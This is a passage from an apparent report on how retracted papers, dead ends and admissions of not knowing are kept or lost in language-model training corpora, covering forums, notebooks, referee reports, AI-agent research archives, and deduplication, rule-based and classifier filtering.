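Given titles and abstracts from eight journals, the models wrongly reported a retraction in only 28 of almost 49,000 usable answers. But retracted papers are also rare. At that error rate, if 200 of 100,000 papers are retracted and the models recognise 15 percent of them, they will flag 30 papers correctly and about 57 wrongly, so only about a third of their warnings will be right. The share would probably be even lower for less prominent papers.

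For papers this prominent, a lack of retraction notices in the training data is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Thelwall thinks the models were probably trained on news of the retractions several times and either didn't retain it or couldn't connect it to a title and abstract. If so, collecting both the paper and its notice isn't enough, because the model also has to learn that the notice applies to the paper.

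Three papers in the study's comparison set turned out to be retracted, and their titles began with the word "RETRACTED". Given the full text, the three models recognised them as retracted in eight of nine cases. This fits the explanation above, but nine answers are very few, and it is much easier to read that a paper was retracted than to remember it.

The models couldn't make up for a missing notice by finding the errors themselves. When asked whether ordinary published articles contained clear errors of method, they answered yes for 58 to 100 percent of them, depending on the model and the journal. Thelwall checked some of these claims and found many were wrong or trivial.

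There is less evidence on whether models repeat retracted claims. Thelwall cites a 2025 study that he and colleagues based on the same collection of prominent papers, which suggested that models might never take a retraction into account when answering a relevant question. McIntosh and Agrawal (2026), in *When Truth Pays the Disinformation Tax*, asked ChatGPT for trustworthy research on soy labels and taste. It recommended a study by the food researcher Brian Wansink as the most relevant, without mentioning that the journal had retracted it in 2017. This is a single answer, and chatbots that search the web can look up a paper's status, but it shows that a product in use in October 2026 could still miss a nine-year-old retraction.

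### Delete or annotate?

The simplest response is to delete retracted papers from the corpus. Rao and colleagues say one reason to study withdrawn preprints is to exclude them from AI systems that search the literature. Deletion takes little effort, and it makes sense for papers with fabricated data or plagiarised text, because the only thing to learn from them is that someone cheated.

Deleting a retracted paper, however, leaves the works that cite it in the corpus, including any that repeat its claim as fact. In Thornhill's data, retracted papers with at least one citation have an average of 21 citing works. Deletion also removes the document to which a warning could be attached. If the retraction notice stays, it refers to a paper that is missing from the training data.

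A corpus builder who deletes every paper on a retraction list also removes good papers. The Retraction Watch list that Thornhill used contained 66,764 retractions, along with 3,713 expressions of concern (warnings about papers in doubt), 1,509 corrections and 160 reinstatements. The list included 2,471 papers that had never been retracted. One was the widely used protocol for COVID-19 PCR tests, which the journal had only corrected.

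The alternative is to keep the paper and put the notice in the same document, which preserves the failed argument together with the reason it failed. The notice would have to come first, and probably again beside the false claim, because training systems often split long documents and a model could otherwise be trained on the claim without the notice. A vague notice such as "withdrawn due to some mistakes" is less useful because it teaches a model that the paper is unreliable but not why.

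Annotation would be easier if publishers followed the recommendations in the National Academies' *Corrections and Retractions*, which call for notices that are free to read, linked to the affected article and accompanied by machine-readable data. Annotation is also less certain to work than deletion, which at least removes the document. Thelwall's result of eight out of nine shows that models can use a label in their input, but not that a label in the training text would change their later output about the paper's claims. Until someone tests that, the case for annotation is strongest for honest errors that the author has explained, such as the integral on page 7. Deleting fabricated papers and notices that give no reason would lose little.

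## Forums, notebooks, referee reports and other sources that keep the record

If the packaging-film student asks for help on a public forum, the post will probably describe the failed weighing in more detail than the group's paper will. Researchers leave accounts like this in many places outside journals. These accounts are incomplete too, because somebody decides what to post, delete and make public.

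The table compares the main sources. The figures for Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, come from PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July*. The count of software projects comes from *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), which describes a training corpus of public domain and openly licensed text.

| Source | What it contains | How people select it | Size | Permission to use |
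|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question-and-answer sites | Admissions of not knowing; dead ends in askers' accounts of what they tried | Members vote, close and delete | About 24 million questions and 36 million answers on Stack Overflow | Open licence, but the official download now excludes language model training |
| Mailing lists and chat logs | The same, often between specialists | Subscribers choose what to raise, with little sorting afterwards | Many scattered archives | Usually no stated licence; Ubuntu's chat logs are in the public domain |
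| Polymath projects in mathematics | Dead ends with reasons | Organisers pick problems that suit a group | About 800 comments in the first project | Varies by blog or forum |
| Laboratory notebooks | Dead ends, often without reasons | Very few laboratories publish theirs | Small in public, vast in private | The author's licence if public; otherwise the employer's consent |
| Referee reports | Critics' doubts; authors' concessions in their replies | Mostly accepted papers | Tens of thousands of reviewed papers on OpenReview | Open licence at *eLife*; varies elsewhere |
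| Trial registries | Null results; reasons for stopping trials | Clinical studies only, and some sponsors don't report | More than 500,000 studies on ClinicalTrials.gov | Free to download; some records include copyrighted material |
| Issue trackers and version histories | Dead ends; retracted attempts | Developers tidy up before sharing | 10 million openly licensed projects in one corpus | The project's own licence |
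| Journals of negative results | Null results | Authors volunteer and referees select | Small, and some have closed | Often an open licence |
| AI agents' archives | Null results; retracted attempts; working messages | Operators choose the topics and what to release | 936 studies in one archive | Depends on the release and on the model provider's terms |

### Unanswered questions

Someone who posts a question usually admits to not knowing something, and a careful asker also lists what they have tried without success. The largest collection of such questions is Stack Exchange, a network that includes Stack Overflow and many smaller sites on subjects such as mathematics and mythology. Members vote on posts, and the asker can mark one answer as accepted.

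Someone knows the answer to most of the questions that go unanswered. Abdelaziz (2026), in *What Ethereum Developers Ask For, and Whether They Get It*, examined all 54,637 questions posted from 2016 to 2025 on the network's site for Ethereum, a blockchain platform. About 18 percent never received an answer, and the yearly share rose from 12 to 31 percent. The share of questions with an accepted answer also fell by 9.40 percentage points between the years up to 2022 and the years after. A shift towards harder topics doesn't explain this drop, which would have been 9.32 points if the mix of topics had stayed the same.

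The person asking mattered much more than the topic. Askers with a reputation score below 10 got an accepted answer 19.8 percent of the time, compared with 66.8 percent for those with a score of at least 10,000. The gap between the best and worst topics was only 17 percentage points. Some newcomers probably got the help they needed and never came back to mark the answer as accepted. Even so, the lack of an accepted answer seems to depend more on who asks, and on how many people are around to help, than on whether anyone knows the answer.

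In *UQ*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried to separate open questions from neglected ones. To build a benchmark for testing language models, they took unanswered questions that people had posted on 80 Stack Exchange sites and narrowed them down in three steps.

| Step | What it removed | Questions left |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | – | About 3,000,000 |
| Fixed rules | Questions less than two years old, or with too few views or votes | 33,916 |
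| Language models | Questions that seemed unclear, unsound, too easy or impossible to check | 7,685 |
| Human reviewers | Duplicates, trivial questions and off-topic questions | 500 |

One of the 500 asks for the largest possible volume of a solid with flat faces whose edges have a total length of 1. The asker mentions the regular tetrahedron, a pyramid with four equal triangular faces, as a reasonable first guess. That guess is wrong because a cube with the same total edge length has about 6 percent more volume. A textbook that gave only the final answer would have no reason to mention the guess.

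Nie and colleagues then collected answers from eight models. An automatic checker built from language models approved at least one answer for 144 of the questions. Human experts examined the answers to 91 of those and found correct ones for 10. Many of the wrong answers cited references that don't exist. The project's website, UQ's *About Unsolved Questions*, also lists 10 solved questions. The highest approval rate it lists is 17.6 percent, for GPT-5, though no person has yet confirmed any of that model's answers. The number of solved questions is a poor guide to how many current models could answer, because the models tested date from 2025 and the number also depends on how many experts volunteer to check.

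The benchmark is also a narrow sample of what people don't know. Nie and colleagues kept 0.02 percent of the questions, selected largely by votes and views, and 395 of the final 500 are about science, mostly mathematics. A question about slime on one type of packaging film would have been too obscure to pass the first step, even if nobody knew the answer. Nie and colleagues also concede that some of the 500 may be unsolved only because few people tried. For training, the much larger set of discarded questions could be more useful, provided each one keeps its date. Without the date, a model trained on an old question but not its later answer could learn that a settled matter is still open.

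### How forums sort their own text

Stack Overflow members can close a question to new answers. *Skill over Scale* (2023) uses data from an old prediction contest, held when about 6 percent of the site's new questions ended up closed. The reasons included "not a real question", "not constructive" and "too localized". The student's question could easily count as "too localized".

Closing forum questions often removes little of value. For *Terminal Lucidity* (2025), a study of problems with text-based computer terminals, researchers at first kept closed questions in case they contained radical ideas, but found that closed and low-scoring questions were often unclear or near-duplicates of better ones. However, *What Challenges Do Developers Face About Checked-in Secrets in Software Artifacts?* (2023) counted 52 closed questions, with up to 49,471 views each, in a sample of 779 about passwords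 and keys left in program code. Unlike closed questions, deleted ones disappear from the data, and PPC Land notes that this makes the counts for older months too low by an unknown amount.

Voting probably does more to shape the text. Askers accept answers that solve their problem, and other members vote for answers they can use. "Nobody knows, and here is why the obvious method fails" can be the most accurate reply, but it leaves the asker's problem unsolved. *The Common Pile* keeps the site's display order, which puts the accepted answer first and ranks the others by votes, so the successful solution comes before any doubtful alternatives in the training text. Mailing lists have no votes and usually don't close threads. Their archives keep each conversation in the order it happened, including threads that nobody finished.

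People have almost stopped posting on forums. Stack Overflow received 207,204 questions in March 2014 and 1,442 in July 2026. Programmers who once described their failed attempts in public now presumably describe them to a chatbot, and the record ends up in a company's private logs.

Permission to use the existing text has also become less clear. Contributors license their posts under Creative Commons terms that allow commercial reuse if the user credits the author and shares adaptations under the same licence. Since July 2024, anyone downloading the official copy has had to agree that it is for "projects that do not include training a large language model", according to Archive Team's *Stack Exchange*. Volunteers publish an unofficial copy, the Stack Exchange Community's *Stack Exchange Data Dump 2025-12-31* (2025), which is 91.6 gigabytes. The June 2025 copy contained made-up entries that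 served as watermarks, according to Academic Torrents' *Stack Exchange Data Dump (2025-12-31)*. The download condition binds the person who accepts it and doesn't cancel the licence on the posts. It is unsettled whether a model trained on those posts counts as an adaptation.

### Mathematics in public

In January 2009 the mathematician Timothy Gowers asked on his blog whether a large group could solve a research problem together in the open. The first Polymath project looked for a new proof of the density Hales–Jewett theorem, a result about patterns that must appear in any large enough collection. Gowers and the physicist Michael Nielsen later counted about 800 mathematical comments by 27 people in 37 days. Participants had to explain why an approach failed, or others would have kept working on it. The comments therefore record failed approaches and the reasons they failed, which the proof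 of the theorem about primes discussed earlier left out.

The fifth Polymath project shows the value of keeping a record of unfinished work. Its participants worked on the Erdős discrepancy problem, which concerns how evenly one can arrange a sequence of +1s and −1s, but they stalled without solving it. In 2015 Terence Tao solved the problem, starting from a reduction they had worked out. If they had relied on conventional journals, they might not have published anything for Tao to build on.

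Polymath is a small and unusual source. Organisers choose problems they think a group can divide up, and famous colleagues can read the posts, which could discourage participants from sharing half-formed ideas. Most failed approaches in mathematics still never appear in public discussion.

In November 2026, Sahay, Sawin and Silberman proposed a Polymath project to extract a readable version of Levent Alpöge's proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a central conjecture about prime numbers. The proof exists only in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and according to Torres (2026), in *No. 036*, no one yet understands it. The organisers are holding the discussion on a public forum. If the project succeeds, the forum will contain the participants' wrong interpretations along with the one that works.

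### Notebooks and version histories

Of these sources, laboratory notebooks are closest to the research, but hardly any are public. The chemist Jean-Claude Bradley began posting his laboratory's experiments online as they happened and in 2006 called the practice open notebook science, but few laboratories followed. Electronic notebooks have made entries searchable and dated, but not public. Employers usually own the notebooks, and publishing an entry can ruin a patent application or reveal a patient's data.

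Even a public notebook can be hard to learn from, because people write entries for themselves. The student's entry about the slime gives a reason for abandoning the method, but a more typical entry might read "Film 3, day 14, 103 mg, repeat", which records a suspicious number without explaining why it is suspicious. Midzic, Ching and Canal point out in *The Missing Half of Science* that an experiment can fail because of the protocol, the timing or the equipment, even if the idea behind it is sound. Without those details, later researchers can't tell a weak idea from a poor test of it, and notebooks rarely have anything like Wang's scope field.

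Software developers record failures more openly, as part of their ordinary work. An issue tracker lists bugs and proposals for a program, with a discussion under each. A version history stores every change that developers save, usually with a message. If a developer reverses a change that broke something, the history keeps the attempt, the reversal and often the reason together, which connects them better than most journals connect a claim and its correction.

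But many developers combine a week of changes into a single clean one before sharing it, which removes the false starts, much as an author does when writing a paper. Data collection can remove corrections instead. *The Common Pile* takes its comments from an archive of activity on GitHub, the largest host of such projects, and the archive doesn't include later edits. If a developer posts a wrong diagnosis and then corrects it by editing the comment, the corpus contains only the wrong version, though a correction posted as a new comment survives. Comments inherit the licence of the project they belong to, which makes permission simpler here than for most sources.

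### What referees doubted

A referee who reads the bacterium paper might ask, "Were the comparison flasks in the same room?" The referee's doubt is useful, but it doesn't show whether the authors had the same worry and didn't mention it. Their reply is often a better record of what they know, because they may concede that they can't answer, or report a failed analysis that they left out of the paper.

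Which reports become public depends on the journal or conference. Many machine-learning conferences run their reviewing on the website OpenReview, and one of the largest, ICLR, publishes reviews of rejected papers as well as accepted ones. Since 2023 the biology journal *eLife* has published reports on every paper it sends to referees, but it declines most submissions without review. *Nature* began letting authors choose to publish their reports in 2020, and in June 2025 it announced that it would publish the reports and replies for every newly submitted research paper it accepts. Reports that led to a rejection stay private, and those presumably contain the most serious objections.

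Referees who expect their reports to be published may also write more politely or cautiously. Their criticisms can be wrong, so a model trained on referee reports would learn what referees say about papers rather than which papers are wrong.

### Compulsory and voluntary records

Trial registries are the main source in which people have to report failure. On ClinicalTrials.gov, the US government's registry, the organisation responsible for a trial describes it and names the main outcome in advance. US law requires the results of many of these trials to appear there whether or not a journal publishes them. If a trial stops early, the record has a short field for the reason. Some entries, such as "too few patients enrolled", document a real dead end, but others, such as "business decision", explain almost nothing. Many organisations report late or not at all.

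Journals of negative results can publish only what researchers choose to write up and submit. The best known, the *Journal of Negative Results in BioMedicine*, opened in 2002 and closed in 2017. It published null results that other journals might have refused. But researchers never wrote up most of the null studies that Franco and colleagues followed, so no journal could have published them. The papers that do appear in these journals also usually report complete studies, so a method that someone dropped after a week is no more likely to appear there than elsewhere.

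Midzic and colleagues argue that all publicly funded research projects should have to report their failures. Funders would withhold the final payment until a project had filed a "closed pathway report" on whatever failed or was discontinued, covering what the researchers tried, their methods, why they stopped and what others should know. This addresses the right stage, because it gives researchers a reason to write. The reports could still be too vague to be useful, like the comments on many withdrawn preprints. A funder would have to read them and send back the empty ones, which costs money.

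### Archives written by AI agents

AI agents, programs in which a language model plans and carries out a task by itself, now produce their own research records. They save their messages, code and failed runs automatically, which removes nearly all the effort of writing things down. That effort explains much of the loss in human research.

The most informative case so far is *A Society of AI Scientists*, which Ahmad, Schmidgall and colleagues published in November 2026. For 12 weeks, 936 agents from 35 laboratories shared a preprint server and produced 936 studies, mostly experiments on small language models. People supplied the computers, budgets and topics but were not supposed to write code or edit papers. According to Maier's *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (2026), the full archive is public, including reviews and about 9,500 chat messages. The figures that follow are also from Maier.

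Negative results earned agents the same credit as positive ones, and other agents cited them just as often. Of the studies, 22.6 percent reported support for their main hypothesis, about half the share in psychology's registered reports. Agents also took back claims in public. In the first laboratory, 20 of 62 agents corrected themselves before publication, 32 times in all. After an editor's warning, another agent found that test answers had leaked into its experiment. Without the leak, accuracy dropped from 91.7 to 64.6 percent, which was no longer statistically significant, and the agent withdrew the paper.

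These results show that a research community can produce a mostly negative record when authors lose nothing by reporting a null result. It is unclear how much the credit rule contributed, because there was no matching group of agents that earned credit only for positive results, and poor guesses can also produce a low success rate. The agents may also have had little opportunity to leave work unpublished, since there were exactly as many studies as agents.

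The result is even harder to apply to people. Agents don't give up a more rewarding paper to write up a null result, and no hiring committee judges them. Equal credit might still help people, as registered reports suggest, but the agents' 22.6 percent is not an estimate of how often human hypotheses would fail if everyone reported honestly.

A comparison with human work in the same archive has a related flaw. It covers continual learning, which means teaching a model new things without making it forget old ones. Of 125 agent studies, 11 percent proposed a fix that beat the strongest existing method, compared with 76 percent of 166 human papers. The human papers had all been accepted at major conferences, where a successful method greatly improves a paper's chances. Human failures are missing from the comparison, so the gap is partly due to publication bias.

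Equal credit also didn't make agents interpret null results correctly. Of the 552 abstracts that reported one, 68 percent treated a non-significant result as proof that no effect existed. The University of Oxford's announcement about human papers gave a figure of 50 percent, though from a different sample. Some agents mistook technical faults for findings. One plotted thousands of errors from an overloaded service as a "collapse" of self-improvement. In a separate trial described in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), a human reviewer criticised an agent for concluding that no useful signals existed after the few it tested failed. Rewarding people or programs for reporting failures changes how many they report, but they still need to learn how to interpret those failures.

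One laboratory founded a journal whose AI referees read only the text of a paper. Ahmad and colleagues tested such referees on 16 flawed drafts and their corrected versions. The referees caught the flaw in 11 of the flawed drafts, but they raised the same objection to 10 of the corrected ones because the authors had disclosed the weakness. An objection was therefore almost useless for telling the two apart, and an author who learns this has a reason to delete the disclosure. The test involved only 16 papers and particular AI referees, so it can't show that human referees also penalize disclosure. In the trial reports that Keserlioglu and colleagues studied, review added statements of limitations.

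Running code was a much better way to check referee criticisms than reading the text. A guest editor turned 276 criticisms into programs and ran them on the authors' data. Of the 156 major criticisms, 77 overturned the paper's main conclusion, as did 24 of the 120 minor ones. About half of the major criticisms therefore didn't overturn it. If a corpus includes such reviews, the result of each check is as useful as the criticism, because only the result shows who was right.

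Other projects are creating similar archives under different rules. In *A Society of Researchers* (2026), about ten thousand agents earn credit for proposals before anyone knows the outcome, much as in a registered report. A negative result therefore doesn't reduce an agent's credit, although it could still affect the agent's reputation. *Autonomous Mathematical Discovery in an Open-World Multi-Agent Environment* (Wesley, 2026) releases every raw dialogue from agents that worked on 14 mathematical problems and case studies. The agents found new results on five of the problems, so the dialogues should also contain a good deal of unsuccessful work. Torres describes MoltJournal, which publicly logs every submission, review and decision by agents, including the rejections that human journals keep private.

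Public access to these archives does not automatically include permission to train on them. About two-thirds of the agents in Ahmad and colleagues' study ran on Anthropic's Claude models, and the large AI companies' terms have generally restricted using their models' output to build competing ones. A corpus builder with permission would still need to deal with the roughly 375 misread null results. Because the agents deposited their data, someone could recalculate the range of effects consistent with each study's data and add it to the abstract, which is seldom possible for papers written by humans.

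## How corpus builders filter and weight this material

Corpus builders take most of their text from the web, usually from Common Crawl, a public archive of web snapshots, and discard nearly all of it. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) applied the steps of *DataComp-LM* (2024), an open project for comparing ways to choose training text, to a pool of raw Common Crawl text. Rule-based cleaning left 13 percent of the tokens (words or parts of words). Removing duplicates and pages with low quality scores cut this to 2.1 percent.

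Three invented pages from the packaging-film project show what such steps can do to documented ignorance:

- A forum thread in which the student asks how to weigh film under slime. Two people suggest rinsing it and drying it, the student replies that neither works, and the thread ends.
- An erratum on its own page, which reads in full, "We withdraw the 40 percent figure because the comparison flasks were colder."
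- A referee report of 800 words that asks, among other things, where the comparison flasks stood.

The outcomes described below for these pages are predictions from published rules, not test results. The order of the steps varies. According to *A Survey of LLM × DATA* (2025), the DataComp-LM (DCLM) pipeline runs its quality classifier last because it takes the most computing.

### Text extraction

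An extraction program has to separate a web page's main text from its menus, advertisements and links. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (*The FineWeb Datasets*, 2024) built FineWeb, a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, from 96 Common Crawl snapshots. They used an extraction program called Trafilatura because Common Crawl's own text files contained too many menus. Trafilatura keeps comments by default, but its documentation suggests leaving out comments and tables to save processing time.

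Other projects differ on whether to keep comments. *Semantic Outlier Removal with Embedding Models and LLMs* (2025) tested prompting a language model to extract the main article, post or discussion and leave out comments. On a page that labels replies as comments, the model could keep the student's question and drop every reply. The annotators for *SWEb* (2024), a Scandinavian corpus, kept comments under blogs and articles, and *ReScraper* (2026) counts them as main content on forums.

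The erratum and the referee report are the main text of their own pages, so they should survive extraction. A correction notice beside an article is more likely to be lost. The extractor in *AICC* (2025) begins by deleting elements such as page headers and sidebars, which rarely contain main content. If a journal puts "This article has been corrected" in a sidebar, the extractor would delete the notice and keep the article.

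Builders also decide how to store a thread. *Dolma* (2024), which describes an open corpus of three trillion tokens, reports that models did better when each Reddit post and comment was a separate item than when threads stayed together. Separating them turns "Try rinsing it" and "That didn't work" into unrelated texts, so the corpus no longer shows that rinsing failed, even though it keeps every word. *The Common Pile v0.1* instead keeps each Stack Exchange question in one document with its answers and comments.

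### Removing duplicates

The web contains many copies of the same text, and training on too many of them can make a model worse. Penedo and colleagues used MinHash, a method that compares documents by their overlapping runs of five words. A program computes 112 numbers for each document, in 14 groups of eight, and treats two documents as duplicates if all eight numbers in any group match. If two documents have a fraction s of their five-word runs in common, each number matches with probability s, so the chance of treating them as duplicates is

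1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴.

That is about 5 percent when s is 0.5, 77 percent when it is 0.75, and over 99.9 percent when it is 0.9.

Deduplication can delete corrections. If a journal adds a 50-word retraction notice to a 5,000-word article, the new version shares 99 percent of its five-word runs with the old one. A deduplication program will almost certainly match the two and keep one copy at random. If one copy with the notice and four without it are online, the notice has a one-in-five chance of surviving.

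Penedo and colleagues removed duplicates within each snapshot separately, so an unmarked copy from an early snapshot can stay in the corpus beside a marked one from a later snapshot. They first tried removing duplicates across all snapshots, starting with the most recent, which would tend to keep the later version, but models trained on that text barely improved. In a snapshot from 2013, the pages this method kept contained more advertisements, keyword lists and badly formatted text than those it removed.

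The three invented pages are safer because they are unusual. If the authors' reply to the referee quoted the whole report and added 800 words of answers, the two documents would overlap by about half and have only a 5 percent chance of matching.

### Fixed rules

Most pipelines next apply simple rules about length, punctuation and repetition. FineWeb's rules remove a page if any of these is true:

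- at most 12 percent of its lines end in punctuation;
- at least 10 percent of its characters are in duplicated lines;
- at least 67 percent of its lines are shorter than 30 characters.

Forum pages can easily break the last rule. If the student's thread has 30 lines and 21 of them are usernames, dates or short replies such as "Thanks, will try", 70 percent of the lines are short and the rule removes the whole page. FineWeb also adopted a rule from an older corpus, C4, that removes any page containing a curly bracket. This rule removes stray program code, but also forum threads about programming, and threads about mathematics if the formulas are still in LaTeX, a typesetting language that uses many curly brackets.

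The erratum is 12 words and 76 characters long, which is too short for many corpora. SWEb's builders drop pages under 100 characters. The Common Pile requires articles from PubMed Central, a medical archive, to have a length above 100, and the erratum is too short whether the unit is words or characters. The builders of peS2o, a collection of academic papers used in several open corpora, also remove papers that are too short. These rules keep the article and remove its correction without anyone having to judge the correction worthless.

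The referee report consists of full sentences and should pass.

### Quality classifiers

A quality classifier is a small model that scores each page, and builders keep the pages above a threshold. Earlier builders relied on human votes. Penedo and colleagues recount that GPT-2's training text contained only pages linked from Reddit posts with a score of at least 3. For GPT-3, OpenAI trained a classifier to recognise pages resembling those Reddit-linked pages, Wikipedia and books.

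To make FineWeb-Edu, an educational subset of FineWeb, Penedo and colleagues had the language model Llama 3 70B rate the educational value of 460,000 pages from 0 to 5, then trained a small model to imitate its scores. They kept pages that scored at least 3, which reduced FineWeb from 15 trillion tokens to 1.3 trillion. A threshold of 2 keeps 5.4 trillion, according to *GneissWeb* (2025).

The scoring instructions award points for relevance to school subjects, coherence and clear style. The student's thread would probably score 1 or 2, since it touches on science but teaches no lesson. The referee report would probably fail because it is too technical. Penedo and colleagues focused the scoring on grade-school and middle-school material so that Llama wouldn't score pages such as research abstracts too highly. But the instructions don't penalise doubt, and a clear explanation of an open question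 could score well.

The DCLM classifier learned from different examples. Half of its 200,000 positive examples came from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions and answers written largely by language models. The other half came from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Each forum example combined a question with its top-scoring answer, which had to score at least 5. The 200,000 negative examples were random web pages.

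The classifier therefore learned from forum text, but only from questions with a popular answer. It also scores pages by their words and pairs of adjacent words, which are a poor guide to whether anyone solved the problem. An unsolved thread uses much the same vocabulary as a solved one, so it could score nearly as well.

In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) measured how both classifiers affect different kinds of page. They sorted a cleaned web corpus of 200 billion tokens into 24 formats and used each classifier to select about 30 billion tokens.

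| Format | Share before | Share after FineWeb-Edu's classifier | Share after DCLM's classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment sections and discussion forums | 8.3% | 4.4% | 12.4% |
| Question-and-answer forums | 0.8% | 1.2% | 2.6% |
| Academic writing | 2.7% | 9.7% | 4.9% |
| Knowledge articles | 3.6% | 15.2% | 6.9% |

The combined share of text from question-and-answer forums, comment sections and discussion forums fell from 9.1 to 5.6 percent with FineWeb-Edu's classifier but rose to 15 percent with DCLM's. This is strong evidence that quality filters don't always push forums out of training text. Still, each classifier kept only about 15 percent of all tokens, so even a format whose share grew lost a lot of text. DCLM's classifier kept about 48 percent of the text from question-and-answer forums and 22 percent of the text from comment sections and discussion forums, while FineWeb-Edu's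 kept about 22 and 8 percent.

These shares don't show which threads survived. Wettig and colleagues also trained models on pages chosen at random to match the mix of topics and formats that each classifier had produced. This reproduced 84 percent of FineWeb-Edu's average benchmark gain but only 35 percent of DCLM's. Much of DCLM's gain therefore comes from how its classifier chooses among pages with the same topic and format. The classifier could be keeping solved threads and dropping unsolved ones, or treating both alike.

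The referee report might do badly with this classifier too. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) repeated DCLM's approach and found that the classifier gave some well-written, informative pages no chance of being high quality. The paper suggests that the classifier had learned to mark down news articles and other text that isn't in question-and-answer form. That could include a list of a referee's objections, which has questions but no answers.

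A page that one classifier rejects may pass another. *Nemotron-CC* (2024) ranked sites by how many high-scoring pages they supplied under FineWeb-Edu's and DCLM's classifiers, and the two top-1,000 lists shared only 368 sites. Using both classifiers recovers more text. Other choices could narrow the selection. *MiniCPM4* (2025) included model-written, textbook-style text among the positive examples, then retrained the classifier on pages it had already sorted, which could strengthen any bias it started with. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes a mathematics corpus whose classifier gives higher scores to clear reasoning and step-by-step solutions. Backtracking is already rare in mathematical web text, and these criteria give builders no reason to keep the few examples that exist.

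Builders use these classifiers because they improve models' scores on standard tests. In experiments by Penedo and colleagues, educational filtering raised scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, from 33 to 37 percent. But every MMLU question has a correct answer, so recognising an open question earns no credit. A builder who tunes a filter on such tests wouldn't notice if the filter removed all the unsolved threads. Keeping more of them may also do little harm, since *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* found pretraining "surprisingly resilient" to text that standard filters remove.

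### Rewriting pages as textbook-style text

Some builders also have a language model rewrite web pages in a cleaner style. They usually do this after filtering, so it can't restore pages that the filters removed. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) includes a prompt for rewriting text in high-quality English like Wikipedia's while keeping all of the content.

Even with such instructions, a model can remove a doubt. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had a model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia and told it to keep every fact and change only style and format. In one page, a review of a chocolate-flavoured tea, the reviewer wrote "I think" before suggesting that chocolate chips at the bottom of the cup had made the last sips sweeter. The model presumably treated "I think" as a matter of style, and in its version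 the position of the chips "resulted in" the sweetness.

The rewrite also raised the page's FineWeb-Edu score from 0.52 to 2.76, which rounds to 3 and passes the threshold. Across all the pages, the average score rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and 6 to 7 percent of them went from failing to passing. Builders who choose between rewrites by quality score could therefore favour an encyclopedic style in which personal doubts are easy to lose.

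The tea review is a single example, and Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz didn't measure how often doubts disappear. *RePro* (2025) compares how faithfully several methods rewrite text. Some methods added material, such as the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand in a page about the Gallipoli campaign. A model trained with a reward for faithfulness kept to the original and removed only advertisements and technical clutter. That is encouraging, but *RePro* doesn't report separately on doubts or false starts.

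When a text records a dead end, rewriting it well matters more than keeping every word. A good textbook version of the student's thread would be more useful than the thread itself, because it would say plainly that weighing fails when the slime outweighs the lost plastic, and that rinsing and drying don't help. A bad version would say that researchers can weigh the film after rinsing and drying it, which turns a record of failure into instructions for repeating it. The referee's question about the flasks could become general advice to keep samples at the same temperature, which is sound but no longer casts doubt on a particular paper.

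### Weighting the sources

Builders can avoid much of this filtering by collecting a source directly. *The Pile* (2021), an early open corpus, included Stack Exchange and Ubuntu's chat logs as separate components. The Common Pile does the same and applies the DCLM classifier only to general web text, with a very low threshold. Its filters kept 93 percent of Stack Exchange documents, 77 percent of GitHub threads and 71 percent of Ubuntu chat documents, compared with 13 percent of ordinary web pages.

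The builders then trained a small model on each large source and gave more weight to sources whose models did well on benchmarks. They assumed that the smaller sources were good. Each source in the table appears six times in the main training run of one trillion tokens. The last column is for the "cool-down", a final stage of about 38 billion tokens drawn from sources the builders considered best.

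| Source | Share of filtered text | Share of main training | Share of cool-down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange | 4.9% | 13.5% | 15.0% |
| GitHub issues and code discussions | 2.2% | 6.1% | 0% |
| Ubuntu chat logs | 0.3% | 0.8% | 0% |
| Wikipedia and related sites, including talk pages | 3.1% | 8.6% | 15.3% |

Forums, issue trackers and chat logs thus made up 7.4 percent of the text and 20.3 percent of the main training. The last row includes Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors argue over changes, but the published figures don't separate them from the articles.

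Most open corpora depend much more on the general web. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that web pages make up over 95 percent of the pretraining tokens for OLMo 2, a family of models with published training data. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) lists seven sources for OLMo 2, none of which is a forum collection. The web pages are the top 10 percent by DCLM's classifier. If they have the mix of formats that Wettig and colleagues found, around 14 percent of OLMo 2's pretraining text comes from forums and comment sections. This estimate is rough because Wettig and colleagues kept the top 15 percent of a slightly different pool. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that web pages supply 76.1 percent of OLMo 3's pretraining tokens and academic PDFs 13.6 percent, which leaves about 10 percent for all other sources.

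The problem with referee reports is different in that there are too few of them. If a builder collected 200,000 reports of 1,000 tokens each, they would total 200 million tokens, or 0.003 percent of OLMo 3's six trillion. Repeating them six times would raise that to only 0.02 percent. A collection of errata would be even smaller. OLMo 3's builders considered only sources large enough to affect pretraining and thought that small, valuable ones belonged in midtraining, a later stage with less text.

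### A count that would settle the question

No one appears to have published a count of ignorance statements in a corpus before and after filtering. The nearest figures come from *Navigating the Grey Area* (2023), which counted phrases such as "It could be" and "Maybe it's" in The Pile's Stack Exchange text. They appeared 436 times per million words in answers and 222 times in questions. These figures describe one source at one stage, so they don't show what a filter removes. The lower rate in questions also fits the earlier evidence that hedges are a poor measure of admitted ignorance.

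A better count would start with a random sample of extracted pages and run it through each later step, recording which pages survive. Annotators who didn't know which pages had survived would mark admissions of not knowing, dead ends and retracted attempts separately. The result might look like this, with invented numbers:

| | Before filtering | After filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 10,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
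| Admissions of not knowing | 8,000 (800 per million words) | 900 (900 per million words) |
| Dead ends | 500 (50 per million words) | 20 (20 per million words) |

In this example, filtering makes admissions slightly more common in the remaining text but cuts the rate of dead ends by 60 percent. A single total for both would hide the drop in dead ends, because admissions are much more numerous.

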